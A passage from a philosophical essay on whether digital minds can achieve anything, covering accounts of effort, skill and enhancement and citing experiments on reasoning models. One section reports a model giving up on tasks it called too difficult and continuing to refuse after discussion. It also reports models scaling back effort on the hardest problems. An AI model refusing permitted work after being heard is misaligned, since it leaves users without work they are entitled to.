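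The agent's beliefs affect only the numerator. Betty doesn't know about her extra capacity, but it still counts in the denominator and lowers her share. It is hard to believe that a gift she never noticed made her race less of an achievement. Von Kriegstein could count capacity as available only if the agent knows she has it, but then a mind that underestimated its powers would score higher than one that judged them correctly.

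### Where digital minds strain the formula

Von Kriegstein wrote about humans, and the following difficulties arise when we extend his formula to digital minds. They all concern the denominator, which depends on how long an agent will live, what it can do and where its boundaries lie. These are usually clear enough for people, but a digital mind might have no natural lifespan, fixed capacity or single body.

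If an undying mind has a goal with no deadline, there is no limit to the effort it could spend on it. Any finite effort, even 5,000,000 units in 100 days, is then zero per cent of what was available. A person with fifty years to live who spends 5,000 units on such a goal also has a low share, about 0.27 per cent, but she can raise it by working more. Hardware doesn't last for ever, so a real mind's share wouldn't be exactly zero, though it could still be too small to matter, however hard the mind worked on any one thing.

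The mind can raise its share too easily by setting itself a deadline. At 100,000 units a day, it can spend 100 units in 86.4 seconds. If it aims to prove the theorem within that time, the same 50 units of work are 50 per cent of its capacity, equal to the person's share. If it allows itself 43.2 seconds, its share is 100 per cent.

Von Kriegstein accepts that someone who gives himself until Friday achieves slightly more than someone who does the same work but has until Sunday. He also says that a man who works for ten hours at half his maximum puts in at least as much percentage effort as one who works for one hour at 60 per cent. Yet if the first man had exactly ten hours to reach his goal and the second had exactly one, the formula gives them 50 and 60 per cent, which is the ranking he wanted to avoid.

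The choice of deadline could decide how much achievement a fast mind can have. In 100 days, the mind could prove 200,000 theorems that each take it 50 units of effort, while the person could prove two that each take her 5,000. If all these goals have the same 100-day deadline, the mind's shares add up to 100 per cent, as do the person's. If each goal instead has the shortest deadline its prover could meet, the mind has 200,000 achievements at full effort and the person has two. A defender of the formula could refuse to count deadlines that an agent sets for no reason, but would need a way to distinguish them from the deadlines people ordinarily set themselves.

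Capacity is also hard to pin down if the mind can rent more hardware. A machine it hasn't yet rented is like money or donated blood, because the mind can decide what happens to it but can't think with it. Once the mind is running on the machine, the machine seems as internal as a brain. If we count only the hardware the mind already runs on, it could raise the share of capacity it uses by moving to a smaller computer. With a capacity of 100 units a day, its 50-unit proof would come to 0.5 per cent rather than 0.0005 per cent. If we also count whatever it could have rented, its share depends on its bank balance, and its achievements shrink whenever computing gets cheaper. Neither the size of its computer nor the amount of hardware it could afford seems to have much to do with how hard the mind tried.

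Copies raise the question of whose capacity we are measuring. Suppose a mind makes itself into a thousand copies, each able to spend 100,000 units a day, and they have one day to solve a problem. One copy spends all its units and solves it while the others stand idle. If each copy is a separate agent, the successful one has a share of 100 per cent, but if the copies together are a single agent, that agent's share is 0.1 per cent. The work is the same either way, but we can't calculate the share until we decide how many agents there are.

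A copy might also exist for one task only. Von Kriegstein accepts that someone who achieves an open-ended goal and dies at thirty has in one sense achieved more than someone who achieves the same goal and lives for decades longer, because she put more of herself into it. Suppose a developer starts a copy, lets it prove the theorem in 43.2 seconds and shuts it down. The copy has put 100 per cent of itself into the proof. In the human case, we imagine someone who had much else to live for and gave a large part of her life to the project. The copy's case lacks that background, so it is hard to see why its proof should be a greater achievement than the same proof by a mind that goes on running.

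### What effort adds to welfare

A view that counts amounts of effort avoids these problems, because an amount needs no denominator. Keller holds such a view about welfare. In the passage Portmore quotes, he says an achievement contributes more to someone's welfare the more productive effort she successfully devotes to it. Productive effort is effort that helps to bring the goal about. On this view, the person gains more from her proof than the digital mind gains from its own, because she put in a hundred times as much effort. If a goal took the mind 5,000,000 units, the mind would gain more from achieving it than she did from her proof. The principle doesn't require intense effort, so easy proofs would each do the mind a little good, whereas on Bradford's account they have no achievement value.

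Portmore agrees with Keller that people gain more from reaching goals in which they have invested more. He imagines three people who want the same thing equally badly. To get it, Abe has to press a button on his television remote once, while Bert has to press his for an hour a day for a year. Carl has the same task as Bert, but his button is twice as stiff and gives him twice as many small aches. Portmore thinks that Carl has the most to gain from success and Abe the least.

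He denies, however, that effort is the right measure of investment. Suppose the works of Hemingway and Tolstoy are equally long and equally rewarding, but Hemingway's come in more volumes and the library lends only five at a time. On Keller's principle, a reader would be better off choosing Hemingway because he would have to make more trips. Likewise, someone would have a reason to do simple sums by hand rather than with a calculator, even if both methods were otherwise equally good for him. Keller accepts that, in this respect, a life goes best when its owner achieves goals that require the greatest possible effort. Portmore finds this incredible. It is especially hard to accept for a digital mind, which could expend an enormous amount of effort on long, undemanding tasks.

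Portmore proposes that what counts is how much the agent gave up. He describes two athletes, Fred and Greg, who train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred is a loner who would rather train than do anything else, while Greg dislikes training and misses his wife and children. Portmore judges that Greg has more to gain from a medal. People can also make a sacrifice before they make any effort. Ed, a teacher, gets a last-minute chance to fly on the space shuttle and misses the birth of his first child to report for training, so he has a lot invested in the flight before his training begins.

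Portmore defines a sacrifice as a deliberate choice of something worse for oneself for the sake of some end. Its size is the difference between the agent's actual welfare and the welfare she would have had if she had done what was best for her. If her welfare is 40 and could have been 50, she has sacrificed 10. When the sacrifice brings about an end that she thinks was worth it, Portmore says the sacrifice is redeemed, and that this is good for her.

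On this view, the value of success depends on what the agent was trying to do. Portmore imagines a Dr Smith who neglects her family for years to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds it, but a stranger destroys her records as she is dying, and no patient ever benefits. Her goal was to cure people, and she wouldn't have made her sacrifices merely to discover a cure, so they remain unredeemed.

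A digital mind with ample time would seem to give up very little to produce a proof. Fifty units are 0.05 per cent of one day's capacity, and the mind can use the other 99,950 for other things it cares about. Even if a problem took all its capacity for months, an undying mind could often do those other things later. People can't get back most of what they sacrifice for their work, because their time is short and their children grow up. The mind could still lose things it can't postpone, such as the last months of a human friend's life. If it had to pay for its hardware, it might also spend money on a proof when the money would have done it more good elsewhere.

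How much the mind gives up also depends on what it enjoys. A mind that, like Fred, preferred its work to everything else would sacrifice nothing, however hard it worked. Its work could still have an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it passes up. Fred could have spent those years doing other worthwhile things, so his training had an opportunity cost, but none of them would have been better for him. Bermúdez and Massin describe a theory on which effort feels unpleasant because it has an opportunity cost, and the feeling directs people towards more valuable things they could be doing. If that theory applied to digital minds, one that could pursue all its valuable projects at once might find nothing a strain.

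Portmore holds that redeeming a sacrifice can at most make up for it, so the digital mind does not miss out by having no sacrifice to redeem. If the mathematician gave up 10 units of welfare for her proof, redemption can restore at most those 10. She has more to gain from succeeding than the mind does only because she had already lost something, and she would have been no worse off had the proof required no sacrifice. Portmore also allows that an achievement can benefit someone who sacrificed nothing for it. His example is Mozart, who by some accounts composed without effort. Mozart's symphonies might still have been good for him because they were difficult by an absolute standard or because they were valuable.

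## Whether a digital mind can exert effort

These ways of measuring effort assume that a digital mind can exert effort. A computer's use of electricity and time is not enough to show this, because a washing machine also uses both and nobody thinks it tries hard. If nothing a digital mind does amounts to effort, then on Bradford's account it has no achievements, even when it solves a problem that uses its full capacity.

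### AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol

In *Artificial Achievements*, Kieval (2023) argues that a machine has already achieved something in Bradford's sense. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Kieval holds that this win has the essential features of an achievement and belongs to AlphaGo itself. But Bradford traces the value of achievements to the exercise of distinctively human capacities, so Kieval also raises the possibility that AlphaGo's achievement has no value.

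AlphaGo easily meets some of Bradford's conditions. The match was a process and the win was its product. The play was competent, since luck doesn't explain four wins in five games against such an opponent. If competence requires some grasp of what one is doing, AlphaGo had a narrow form of that grasp, because it could estimate how likely a position was to lead to a win.

One might credit the win to DeepMind's engineers, just as we credit a calculator's correct sums to its designers. The best evidence against this is a move in the second game that baffled the commentators. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, AlphaGo calculated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times, and played it anyway. The engineers had not programmed that move. Their achievement was to build a system that could find it, which doesn't cancel AlphaGo's achievement any more than a coach's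 success cancels a champion's. This comparison assumes that AlphaGo was trying to win. Fletcher holds that an achiever must have aims, and it is debatable whether a program has an aim just because it picks the moves that raise its estimated chance of winning.

Effort is the condition that AlphaGo is most likely to fail. It used a great deal of computing to search through many possible continuations before each move. But in a passage that von Kriegstein quotes, Bradford describes effort as exertion of will. Her examples are getting out of a cosy bed, lifting heavy groceries, staying focused in a boring lecture and pushing oneself to understand a difficult text. AlphaGo searched without having to overcome any reluctance or distraction.

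This makes it hard to see how AlphaGo's win could be an achievement without value. If AlphaGo did not exert a will, then on Bradford's account the match was not difficult for it, and the win was not an achievement. If it did exert a will, it exercised one of the two capacities that make achievements valuable, and its win could be worthless only if exercising a will is good in humans but not in machines. Kieval could avoid the dilemma by counting AlphaGo's computing as effort that involves no will, but that would require another way to distinguish effort from merely using resources. Otherwise, a washing machine would also count as making an effort.

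### Feeling strain and spending resources

When people try hard, they usually feel strained, and they also give a task attention and energy that they could have given to something else. A digital mind might devote its resources to a task without feeling anything like strain. Whether that would count as effort depends on the account of effort.

Dunkle takes Bradford to mean that effort is a feeling of strain. On that view, a mind that felt no strain would make no effort. On von Kriegstein's account, it could make a great deal of effort, provided it used its resources intentionally. He thinks people regard forcing themselves as part of effort only because they nearly always have some distraction to resist.

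The word "intentional" is important in this account. A calculator takes more steps to multiply longer numbers, but it can't stop early or save its steps for a sum that matters more. We can naturally develop von Kriegstein's idea by saying that an agent exerts effort only if it controls how many resources it uses, and could have used fewer or used them on something else. We can call this functional effort, because it concerns what the agent does with its resources rather than how doing so feels.

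If a drug removed the mathematician's feeling of strain but changed nothing else about her year of work, she would still follow the same false trails and miss the same evenings with her friends. It is hard to believe that her proof would no longer be an achievement. If another drug made tying one's shoelaces feel exhausting, although it took no more strength or attention than before, few people would call tying them a great achievement. Both cases suggest that functional effort matters more than the feeling of effort.

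A defender of felt effort can reply that the first drug changes more than it seems to. If the mathematician never feels an urge to stop, she never has to make herself continue, and people admire her partly for making herself continue. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that overcoming reluctance matters, rather than strain itself. A mind could have competing inclinations and overcome one of them without feeling strained.

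The accounts differ widely on what a digital mind gains if it spends half its capacity on a hard problem and solves it without feeling strain.

| Account | What matters | What the mind gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bradford, if effort is a feeling | Intense felt effort | No achievement value, though it still exercises reason |
| Bradford, if effort is exertion of will, however it feels | Intense exertion of will | Full achievement value, if it has a will and exerts it intensely |
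| Von Kriegstein | The share of its resources that it spends intentionally | As much credit for effort as a person who spends half of hers |
| Keller | The amount of productive effort | More the more it spends, if spending resources is enough for effort |
| Portmore | What it sacrifices | Nothing for effort as such; a redeemed sacrifice only if the work cost it some welfare |
| Dunkle | The effort its competitors would need | The same as if it had felt strained |

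Keller's examples fit the functional reading. In a passage that von Kriegstein quotes, Keller says that someone who completes a marathon on one leg contributes more productive effort than someone who completes it on two, and he doesn't mention how either runner feels.

Dunkle adopts the felt notion of effort for convenience but says his account could work with other notions. The choice would matter for digital minds. If a mind's competitors were all digital minds that never felt strain, every task would count as equally effortless for all of them on the felt notion, and none of them could do anything difficult.

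### Do AI systems work harder on harder problems?

Experiments on present AI systems provide evidence about functional effort, because researchers can check whether a system uses more computation on harder problems and whether it controls how much it uses. These experiments can't show whether a machine feels strain.

Most of this evidence comes from reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers. Researchers use the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model writes as a rough measure of how much work a problem took.

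De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the number of tokens that models used with the time that people took on the same problems. They used tokens for the models because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Their published study covered seven types of problem. Simple arithmetic took the least work for both people and models, and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids took the most. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation between tokens and time averaged 0.57 across problems of the same type and reached 0.97 across types, where 1 would be a perfect match, though the second figure rests on only seven types.

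A model might achieve this match by learning which problems look hard. For example, people find some forms of logical argument difficult, and a model could write more whenever it recognised one. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. Each of 120 people read 40 short puzzles from a set of 160 and chose the better of two explanations for each. In one puzzle, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance.

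After Arthur allowed for the length of the puzzles, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The number of tokens was therefore related to people's response times, but only loosely, accounting for between 5 and 30 per cent of the remaining variation. This relationship may not depend much on training models to reason. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, had a correlation of 0.20, and the difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not statistically reliable.

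Functional effort requires an agent both to use more computation on harder problems and to control how much it uses. Hu and Wang tested two models that have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Changing the setting made little difference to how many tokens the models used, and on arithmetic it made almost none. The correlation between types of problem stayed at about 0.89 throughout. They conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that training has already fixed how many tokens the model uses on each problem.

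If they are right, the extra tokens may be less like effort than like a runner's pulse, which rises as the race gets harder but which she can't control at will. But training and habit also shape how hard people work, and we still count their work as effort. Whether the extra tokens count as effort depends on whether the model can adjust how many it uses as it goes along, which this experiment didn't test.

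Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, comes closer by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones. Some people seem to have given up early, since the median person made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest. The models, by contrast, reasoned for longer when they failed.

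So a long stretch of reasoning may show that a model is lost rather than trying hard. The contrast with people doesn't always hold, though. On one of Wang's other tasks, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Wang also had only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the results compare models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't. They can't show whether the same model would persist for longer on a failed attempt than on a successful one.

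### Giving up on problems that are too hard

Models don't always persist. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave them puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. The models used more tokens at first as the puzzles got harder. Near the point where they stopped solving the puzzles, they began to use fewer, although they were well below their token limit. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) reports a similar peak and decline for OpenAI's o3-mini.

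Those models are old, and we can't infer what current ones can do from the point at which they failed. But Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, found a similar decline in some newer models. They sorted 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, into four levels. People have already solved the problems at the lowest level, and a solution to any problem at the highest would be a major breakthrough. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens at the lowest level and 73,900 at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900, while Kimi K2.6's rose from 60,900 to 64,100.

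Models also changed strategy more often on the hardest problems. GLM 5.1 did so about once per 1,000 tokens at the lowest difficulty level and three times at the highest. Another model's reasoning included the sentence "I'm going to fail" shortly before the model submitted a guess. Wang and colleagues suggest that models abandon each line of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard.

This could be a sign of control. An agent with limited resources benefits from stopping when further work is unlikely to help, as some of the people in the grid experiment seem to have done. But it could be a side effect of training. A model rewarded on problems of moderate length might never have learned to do anything useful with a longer attempt. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by making success more valuable to the model and seeing whether it kept going for longer.

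The decline also matters for the argument that a mind with a greater capacity for effort could have greater achievements. Such a mind has to put in the effort as well as face problems that would take all of it, and some present systems put in less effort on the problems that might seem to need the most.

### Whether models prefer harder tasks

Some developers have begun to study whether their models have preferences about their work. Anthropic included its first welfare assessment in the 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and behaviour.

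For its 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, lists a task's difficulty, along with its helpfulness and harmlessness, among the strongest predictors of whether a model would choose it. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. Anthropic reports that in long interviews, the model also spoke positively about working on hard and interesting tasks.

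The same card describes behaviour that points the other way. Several users at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview gave up on a task, saying that it was too difficult and that it did not wish to continue, and kept refusing even after further discussion. Anthropic thinks these may be more than isolated incidents.

If the preference for difficulty were genuine, it would resemble the choices of the people in Bradford's utopia, who look for challenges they don't need, but it would not show that the work felt like a strain. A mind that liked hard tasks might be more like Billy, who gets straight to work on his mathematics test, than like Liz, who has to keep her mind off her novel. The refusals are better evidence of something to overcome, since a mind that would rather stop can continue only by acting against that inclination.

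However, training could have produced all this behaviour. Developers want models that will take on hard work, and they may have trained Mythos Preview to choose it and speak well of it. In 83 per cent of a larger set of automated interviews, the model itself raised the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, often remarked that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to respond.

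The preference tests and token counts show at most that some systems do part of what functional effort requires, since these systems tend to use more tokens on problems that people find harder, at least until the problems become too hard. Neither kind of evidence shows that any present system feels effort or has welfare.

### Whether reason and will are good only in humans

Even if a digital mind has a will and exerts it, Kieval's worry about value arises, because Bradford chose reason and the will by looking for capacities characteristic of *humans*. Whether the mind gains anything depends on why those capacities are good.

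The view that reason and will are good because they are human has an implausible consequence for aliens. An alien might find Everest as hard to climb as we do, train for years, nearly turn back twice, and reach the summit exhausted. If reason and will are good only in humans, her climb has no value as an achievement, although the same climb by a human would have a great deal. It is hard to see why being human should make that difference when the struggle is the same.

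A perfectionist can reply that what is good for something depends on its nature. Deep roots are good for an oak but useless to a hawk. On this view, any being, human or not, does well by exercising the capacities characteristic of its kind. The alien's climb is then valuable if will and reason are central to her nature, as they presumably are.

This works less well for digital minds, because their nature is unclear. Bradford identifies a kind's nature partly by what its members can hardly avoid doing, and every language model predicts tokens. But it would be strange if predicting tokens well were the main thing that made a model's life go well. Bradford could say that this capacity isn't worth exercising for its own sake, but then she needs a standard of worth that doesn't come from the model's nature. Designers could also choose what is characteristic of a new kind of mind. If they built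 one whose central capacity was counting blades of grass, counting grass would be among the best things it could do for itself, and they could make its life go well by giving it grass to count.

The remaining possibility is that exercising reason and will is good for any being that has them and has a welfare. This gives the right result for the alien and doesn't let designers decide what is worth doing. But it creates a problem for perfectionists, who wanted to explain why certain things are good for us by pointing to human nature. They can't do so if reason and will would be just as good in a being with a different nature. They have to say that these capacities are simply worth exercising, which is close to what an objective-list theorist says about the items on her list.

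That drawback seems worth accepting, because the alternatives either exclude the alien arbitrarily or make a digital mind's good depend on what its designers happened to choose. On this view, AlphaGo's win could have value even though AlphaGo is a machine. Whether it does depends on whether AlphaGo has a welfare, whether it has a will, and whether an ability to reason only about Go is enough of the capacity that perfectionists value.

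## Ease that comes from skill

If exercising reason and will is good for any being that has them, a digital mind could gain a great deal from hard work. But on Bradford's account, it would gain no achievements from easy work. The best-known counterexample is her own case of a virtuoso violinist, Jascha Heifetz, who plays Paganini's notoriously hard caprices flawlessly and without effort. Hirji points out that her account also seems to imply that an amateur who struggles through the same music, making mistakes, achieves more than Heifetz.

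Pritchard thinks that when the golfer Tiger Woods sinks a putt with ease, or the tennis player Rafael Nadal hits an easy winner, the success is an achievement. Raising one's arm is easy too, but nobody would normally call it an achievement. Pritchard explains the difference by saying that a success is an achievement if it comes from a very high level of the relevant ability, as the putt does, or if the agent uses her ability to overcome a significant obstacle, as someone does when she raises an arm that she hurt in a car accident. If a very high level of ability is enough, a digital mind can achieve something by proving a hard theorem without strain.

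### Two replies on behalf of effort

Bradford tries to explain why Heifetz's performance seems to be an achievement. In a passage von Kriegstein quotes, she says it is an achievement relative to talented violinists, who would find the caprices difficult, but not *for Heifetz*. Von Kriegstein replies that because Heifetz was the one who played, any achievement was his, and Bradford can say only that the performance would have been an achievement for some other violinist. He compares her reply to saying that when a boy who hates chocolate has to eat a chocolate bar, there is pleasure, though not for him, because most children his age would enjoy it.

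Bradford could reply that the performance only looks like an achievement, because we imagine how hard it would be for someone else. But the violinist himself may see it as one. Hirji describes a very good violinist who plays two pieces with equal ease, a beginner's tune and an extremely complex work that he has practised for months. He takes no special pride in the tune, but it would be natural for him to be proud of the complex piece and of having played it without a struggle. He might be proud partly because he knows that other violinists would struggle, so the example doesn't refute Bradford. But it shows that the player, as well as the audience, can distinguish between two performances that took equally little effort.

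Hirji and von Kriegstein both consider a second reply, that the real achievement was learning to play so well. Hirji tests it with a violinist who trains for years, prepares a piece for months, and injures his wrist before the concert. He has all the skill he gained from practice, yet he seems to have achieved less than if he had played the concert effortlessly. So the performance appears to be a further achievement.

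Bradford could say that the injured violinist misses out on a success rather than an achievement. On her later theory, attaining an end has value even when it is easy. This view explains why the injury matters, but it treats playing the caprices as the same kind of success as answering the telephone. Von Kriegstein finds it similarly odd that, if Heifetz really makes no effort, the caprices are no more difficult for him than the alphabet song.

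Von Kriegstein's own objection to the reply about practice uses the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. Messi trained hard, but so did nearly every other professional, and some player in the lower leagues has surely trained just as hard and become only mediocre. If training explained the value of Messi's play, that player would achieve as much as Messi does.

Wongsamut (2025), in *Ethics of Genetic Enhancement and Diminished Achievements*, defends the reply by adding up all the difficulties a virtuoso faced in going from beginner to master. The total will probably exceed the amateur's, which removes the embarrassing comparison between them. But it doesn't help with the mediocre player who trained as hard as Messi. It also leaves unclear how much of the total belongs to any one performance. If Heifetz plays the caprices on a hundred evenings, either his years of practice count a hundred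 times over or most of the performances get their value from something else.

Wongsamut adds that Bradford's 2013 paper allows great skill to make one achievement more valuable than another that is equally difficult. But skill can only raise the value of something that is already an achievement, and on Bradford's account an effortless performance like Heifetz's is not an achievement.

These replies rest on the idea that skill matters only through effort, either the effort it took to acquire or the effort that less skilled people need to make up for lacking it. Von Kriegstein uses Olympic diving to argue against this idea. Officials rank dives by difficulty, but a harder dive need not take more strength, and even among dives that require full concentration, some are harder than others. Learning a dive may depend on a sudden insight that no amount of effort can force. Likewise, good violinists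 who attempt the caprices may try no harder than they do with a slightly easier piece, but they are more likely to make a mistake.

Von Kriegstein counts Heifetz's performance as an achievement, but a lesser one than Messi's equally extraordinary feats, because Messi's take enormous effort. On this view, a digital mind's effortless proof would be worth something, but less than if the mind had needed to try.

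### Reaching the limit of a capacity

Hirji drops the difficulty requirement. On her account, an achievement is a process ending in a product that the agent competently causes and that tests the limit of one of the agent's perfectionist capacities. Hirji tentatively lists these capacities as practical reason, theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability, and thinks the will plausibly belongs there too.

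People often use a capacity without coming near its limit. A professional athlete uses her physical ability to walk across a room, and an artist uses her creativity to doodle. The athlete approaches her limit in a record-breaking marathon, and the artist in an elaborate work. An activity doesn't have to reach the limit, but the closer it comes, the more valuable the achievement, other things being equal. Hirji admits that "testing the limit" is vague, but replies that Bradford's account is just as vague about how much effort is enough.

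The will reaches its limit only in a great struggle, but a musician may reach the limit of her skill in playing that feels easy, because having to labour over the notes would show that she hadn't fully mastered them. Hirji finds the same pattern in Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely self-controlled one. Both recognise the right action and perform it, but the self-controlled person has to overcome strong desires to do something else, while the virtuous person wants to act well and enjoys it. Aristotle thought the virtuous person better, and philosophers in the Kantian tradition have disputed that. Hirji doesn't need to decide who deserves more praise, only to observe that the self-controlled person exercises her will more, while the virtuous person has developed her capacity for moral action more fully.

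Hirji therefore judges an achievement separately for each capacity. Heifetz's playing is a great achievement of musicianship but barely one of will. This explains why people admire both effortless mastery and dogged struggle. But the account gives no overall ranking when two people each do better on a different capacity. That is tolerable for admiration, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which person has gained more welfare.

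The separate judgements also help us assess obstacles. Suppose that Judith and William Shakespeare, in Hirji's *A Tale of Two Poets*, face equal difficulty and exert equal effort. William spends his effort drafting and revising until he is satisfied. Judith spends most of hers finding time between chores and persuading herself that writing isn't a trivial distraction for a woman in her position. William's obstacles are part of writing, so overcoming them exercises his creativity as well as his will, whereas Judith's are outside it and take effort away from her poems. Hirji concludes that Judith's achievement is largely psychological rather than creative.

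Hassan relied on the same distinction when he contrasted a heavier bar with numb fingers. Many achievements are difficult because the obstacles within an activity demand several capacities at once. Climbing Everest takes great willpower, endurance, technical skill and good judgement, and the conditions that test one of these tend to test the others.

Hirji denies that Judith's real problem is her failure to reach her goal of writing great poetry, because this would imply that she would have achieved more had she aimed only at mediocre sonnets. Even if injustice had kept her from ever imagining that she could write a masterpiece, she would still have failed to achieve what she was capable of.

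In *A Tale of Two Songwriters*, Hirji agrees with Bradford that Taylor, the gifted songwriter, and Katy, the less gifted one, achieve the same amount. Her reason is that each has written the best songs she could. The two accounts differ if Taylor suffers a concussion. While she recovers, her songs are no better than Katy's, and headaches and memory lapses make her work harder than Katy. On Bradford's account, Taylor's achievement is then greater than Katy's. On Hirji's, it is greater as an exercise of will but smaller as a creative achievement, because Taylor's songs fall short of what she can do.

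This verdict depends on which limit of ability we use, since these may be the best songs Taylor can write with a concussion. Hirji distinguishes what an agent can do now from what she could do with a fully developed capacity. A novice violinist who plays a simple piece flawlessly for the first time achieves something relative to his present ability, while Judith falls short of the poet she could have become. Hirji thinks the most valuable achievements reflect a fully developed capacity.

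### How close a digital mind comes to its limit

On this account, a digital mind's proof can be an achievement even if it came easily. The proof's value depends on how close it comes to the best the mind can do. A mind that could prove far harder theorems gains little from proving a routine one, just as a skilled violinist gains little from playing a beginner's tune.

| Case | Bradford | Hirji |
|---|---|---|
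| Heifetz plays the caprices effortlessly | Not an achievement for him | A great musical achievement |
| An amateur struggles competently through them | An achievement, if the effort is intense enough | An achievement of will, and a musical one if he plays near his limit |
| A digital mind easily proves a theorem far below its limit | Not an achievement | Little or no achievement |
| A digital mind fluently proves a theorem near its limit | Not an achievement, unless it makes an intense effort | A great intellectual achievement |
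| A digital mind struggles with faulty tools to prove a simple theorem | An achievement, if it exerts its will intensely enough | At most an achievement of will |

A mind that finds a proof easily could presumably have proved something harder, and Heifetz may not be near his limit when he plays the caprices with ease. But a task may feel easy even near an agent's limit, because extra effort doesn't always extend what the agent can do. A violinist who tries too hard, for example, may play worse. Playing can also become more fluent and expressive long after the player has learned the notes. A proof leaves less room for such improvement, since it is either valid or invalid, though it can be more or less elegant. Effortless achievement in mathematics is most likely where success depends on having an idea that effort can't force.

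A digital mind's limit is also hard to define. If only its present capacity matters, it could bring itself closer to its limit by moving to a smaller computer, which was also a problem for von Kriegstein's percentage formula. Taylor's concussion suggests that we should compare work done in a reduced state with what the mind can normally do.

Measuring the mind against its fully developed capacity creates the opposite problem. A violinist's skill matures within a few decades, but a digital mind might keep adding hardware and knowledge for as long as it exists. If it has no fully developed state, everything it does falls short of what it could do later. Its normal ability at the time seems a better standard. By that standard, if the mind found a theorem hard to prove last year, proving it was a real achievement, but proving a similar one after an upgrade may hardly count as an achievement.

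### Whether ease has to be earned

Heifetz practised for years before the caprices became easy, whereas a digital mind might have its skills from the moment it exists. Philosophers have discussed a similar difference in debates about enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or gene editing to improve healthy people's abilities. Michael Sandel, whom Forsberg and Skelton quote, argues that hitting seventy home runs with the help of steroids is a lesser achievement than hitting them through training and effort. He thinks that the more a player's success depends on enhancement, the more our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist.

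Forsberg and Skelton imagine a violinist called Nigel, who normally has to work hard to play the caprices. He takes an enhancement and plays them as well and as effortlessly as Heifetz. On Bradford's account, the two performances are alike, since neither takes effort. On Hirji's account, both can count as achievements, provided each player competently tests the limit of his ability. Forsberg and Skelton support this with a variation in which Nigel is already gifted and skilled but easily distracted, and the enhancement gives him just enough focus and motivation to play at his best. This case is relatively easy to accept because the enhancement only removes an obstacle to using a skill he already has, and it would be harder to accept one in which an implant supplied the skill itself.

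Forsberg and Skelton argue that whether an implant takes over the player's role as the cause of the music depends on what she understands. On Bradford's account, someone competently causes a result if, while acting, she has enough justified true beliefs about how her activity brings it about. In one of their cases, Peter secretly drugs Larry's tea, which makes Larry give to the most effective charities. Larry has little idea what is moving him, so the giving may not be his achievement. Bill, by contrast, chooses a brain implant that helps him overcome his parochial attitudes to charity. He knows what it does and still has to work at giving more, so he may well meet the condition. Requiring him to understand how the implant works as well seems too strict, since few violinists could explain how their own brains and muscles produce the music.

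Wongsamut thinks enhancement does make achievements less valuable. A swimmer who wins an Olympic gold medal with a reach lengthened by gene editing has overcome less than a rival who wins without it. Wongsamut applies the same reasoning to equipment, so a runner who matched Eliud Kipchoge's marathon of under two hours in basic shoes would have achieved more than Kipchoge did in advanced ones. This is consistent, but the reasoning is hard to limit to enhancement and equipment. Michael Phelps has an unusually long reach by nature, and Wongsamut replies that his discipline mattered more to his success. That may be so, but a long reach makes swimming easier whether it is natural or engineered. Anyone who discounts the enhanced swimmer's medal because of his reach should also discount Phelps's.

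Talent is therefore the main reason to doubt that ease must be earned. Messi didn't earn the gifts that set him apart from equally hard-working players, yet they seem to make his achievements greater. Pritchard makes a similar point about luck in one's surroundings. In his example, an archer skilfully hits a target, unaware that force fields protect all the others. He was lucky to be in a position to succeed, but the shot is still his achievement. We can extend this to abilities. Someone may be lucky to have a skill and still deserve credit for what she does with it.

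There is also a case for requiring that skill be earned. Perfectionists value developing capacities as well as exercising them, and a person who wakes up with a new skill has skipped the development. Hirji's explanation of why effortless playing is admirable gives this stricter view some support. She says that the violinist's ease reflects how far he has honed his skill, whereas ease from an implant would reflect only the quality of the implant. But her definition of achievement doesn't require the agent to have reached her limit by practice.

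It seems best to treat practice and performance as separate goods. A violinist who practises but can't perform because of an injured wrist has only the good of practice, while someone whose implant lets her play the caprices without practising has only the good of performance. Each has less than a violinist who practises for years and then gives the concert. If so, unearned ease would not reduce the value of the performance, but the performer would lack the good of having developed the skill.

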